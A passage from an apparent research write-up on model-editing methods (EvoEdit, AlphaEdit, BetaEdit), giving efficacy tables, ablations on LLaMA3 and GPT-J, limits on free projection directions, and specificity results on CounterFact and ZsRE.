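| More probable of two answers, batches of 100 | EvoEdit | 98.3% | 91.2% | 63.9% |
| Top prediction, one edit at a time | AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top prediction, one edit at a time | BetaEdit | 73.2% | 57.4% | 10.2% |

In LLaMA3, removing either BetaEdit's penalty or its updated projector reduced efficacy on CounterFact after 5,000 edits from 89.0% to zero. In GPT-J, removing either one reduced efficacy by less than one point. LLaMA3 also collapsed when the penalty's weight was 10 or less, while a weight of 10,000 restricted the updates so much that the model learned new facts less well.

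EvoEdit can run out of free directions as edits accumulate. In the original small example, the first edit uses up the only free direction, so $P_{\text{new}}$ is zero. Llama's down-projections have 14,336 input directions, and each edit can use up one of them in every edited layer. Ten thousand facts with unrelated keys could take up about 70% of the space, and about 14,300 could fill it. Similar keys use up less space, but they also make edits interfere with each other.

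BetaEdit reduced accuracy mainly on questions about subjects closely related to the edited ones, where interference is most likely. LLaMA3 answered 21.8% of these specificity questions in CounterFact correctly before editing and 10.2% after 10,000 edits. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark whose specificity questions lie outside the scope of the edit, its score rose from 37.2% to 43.9%.
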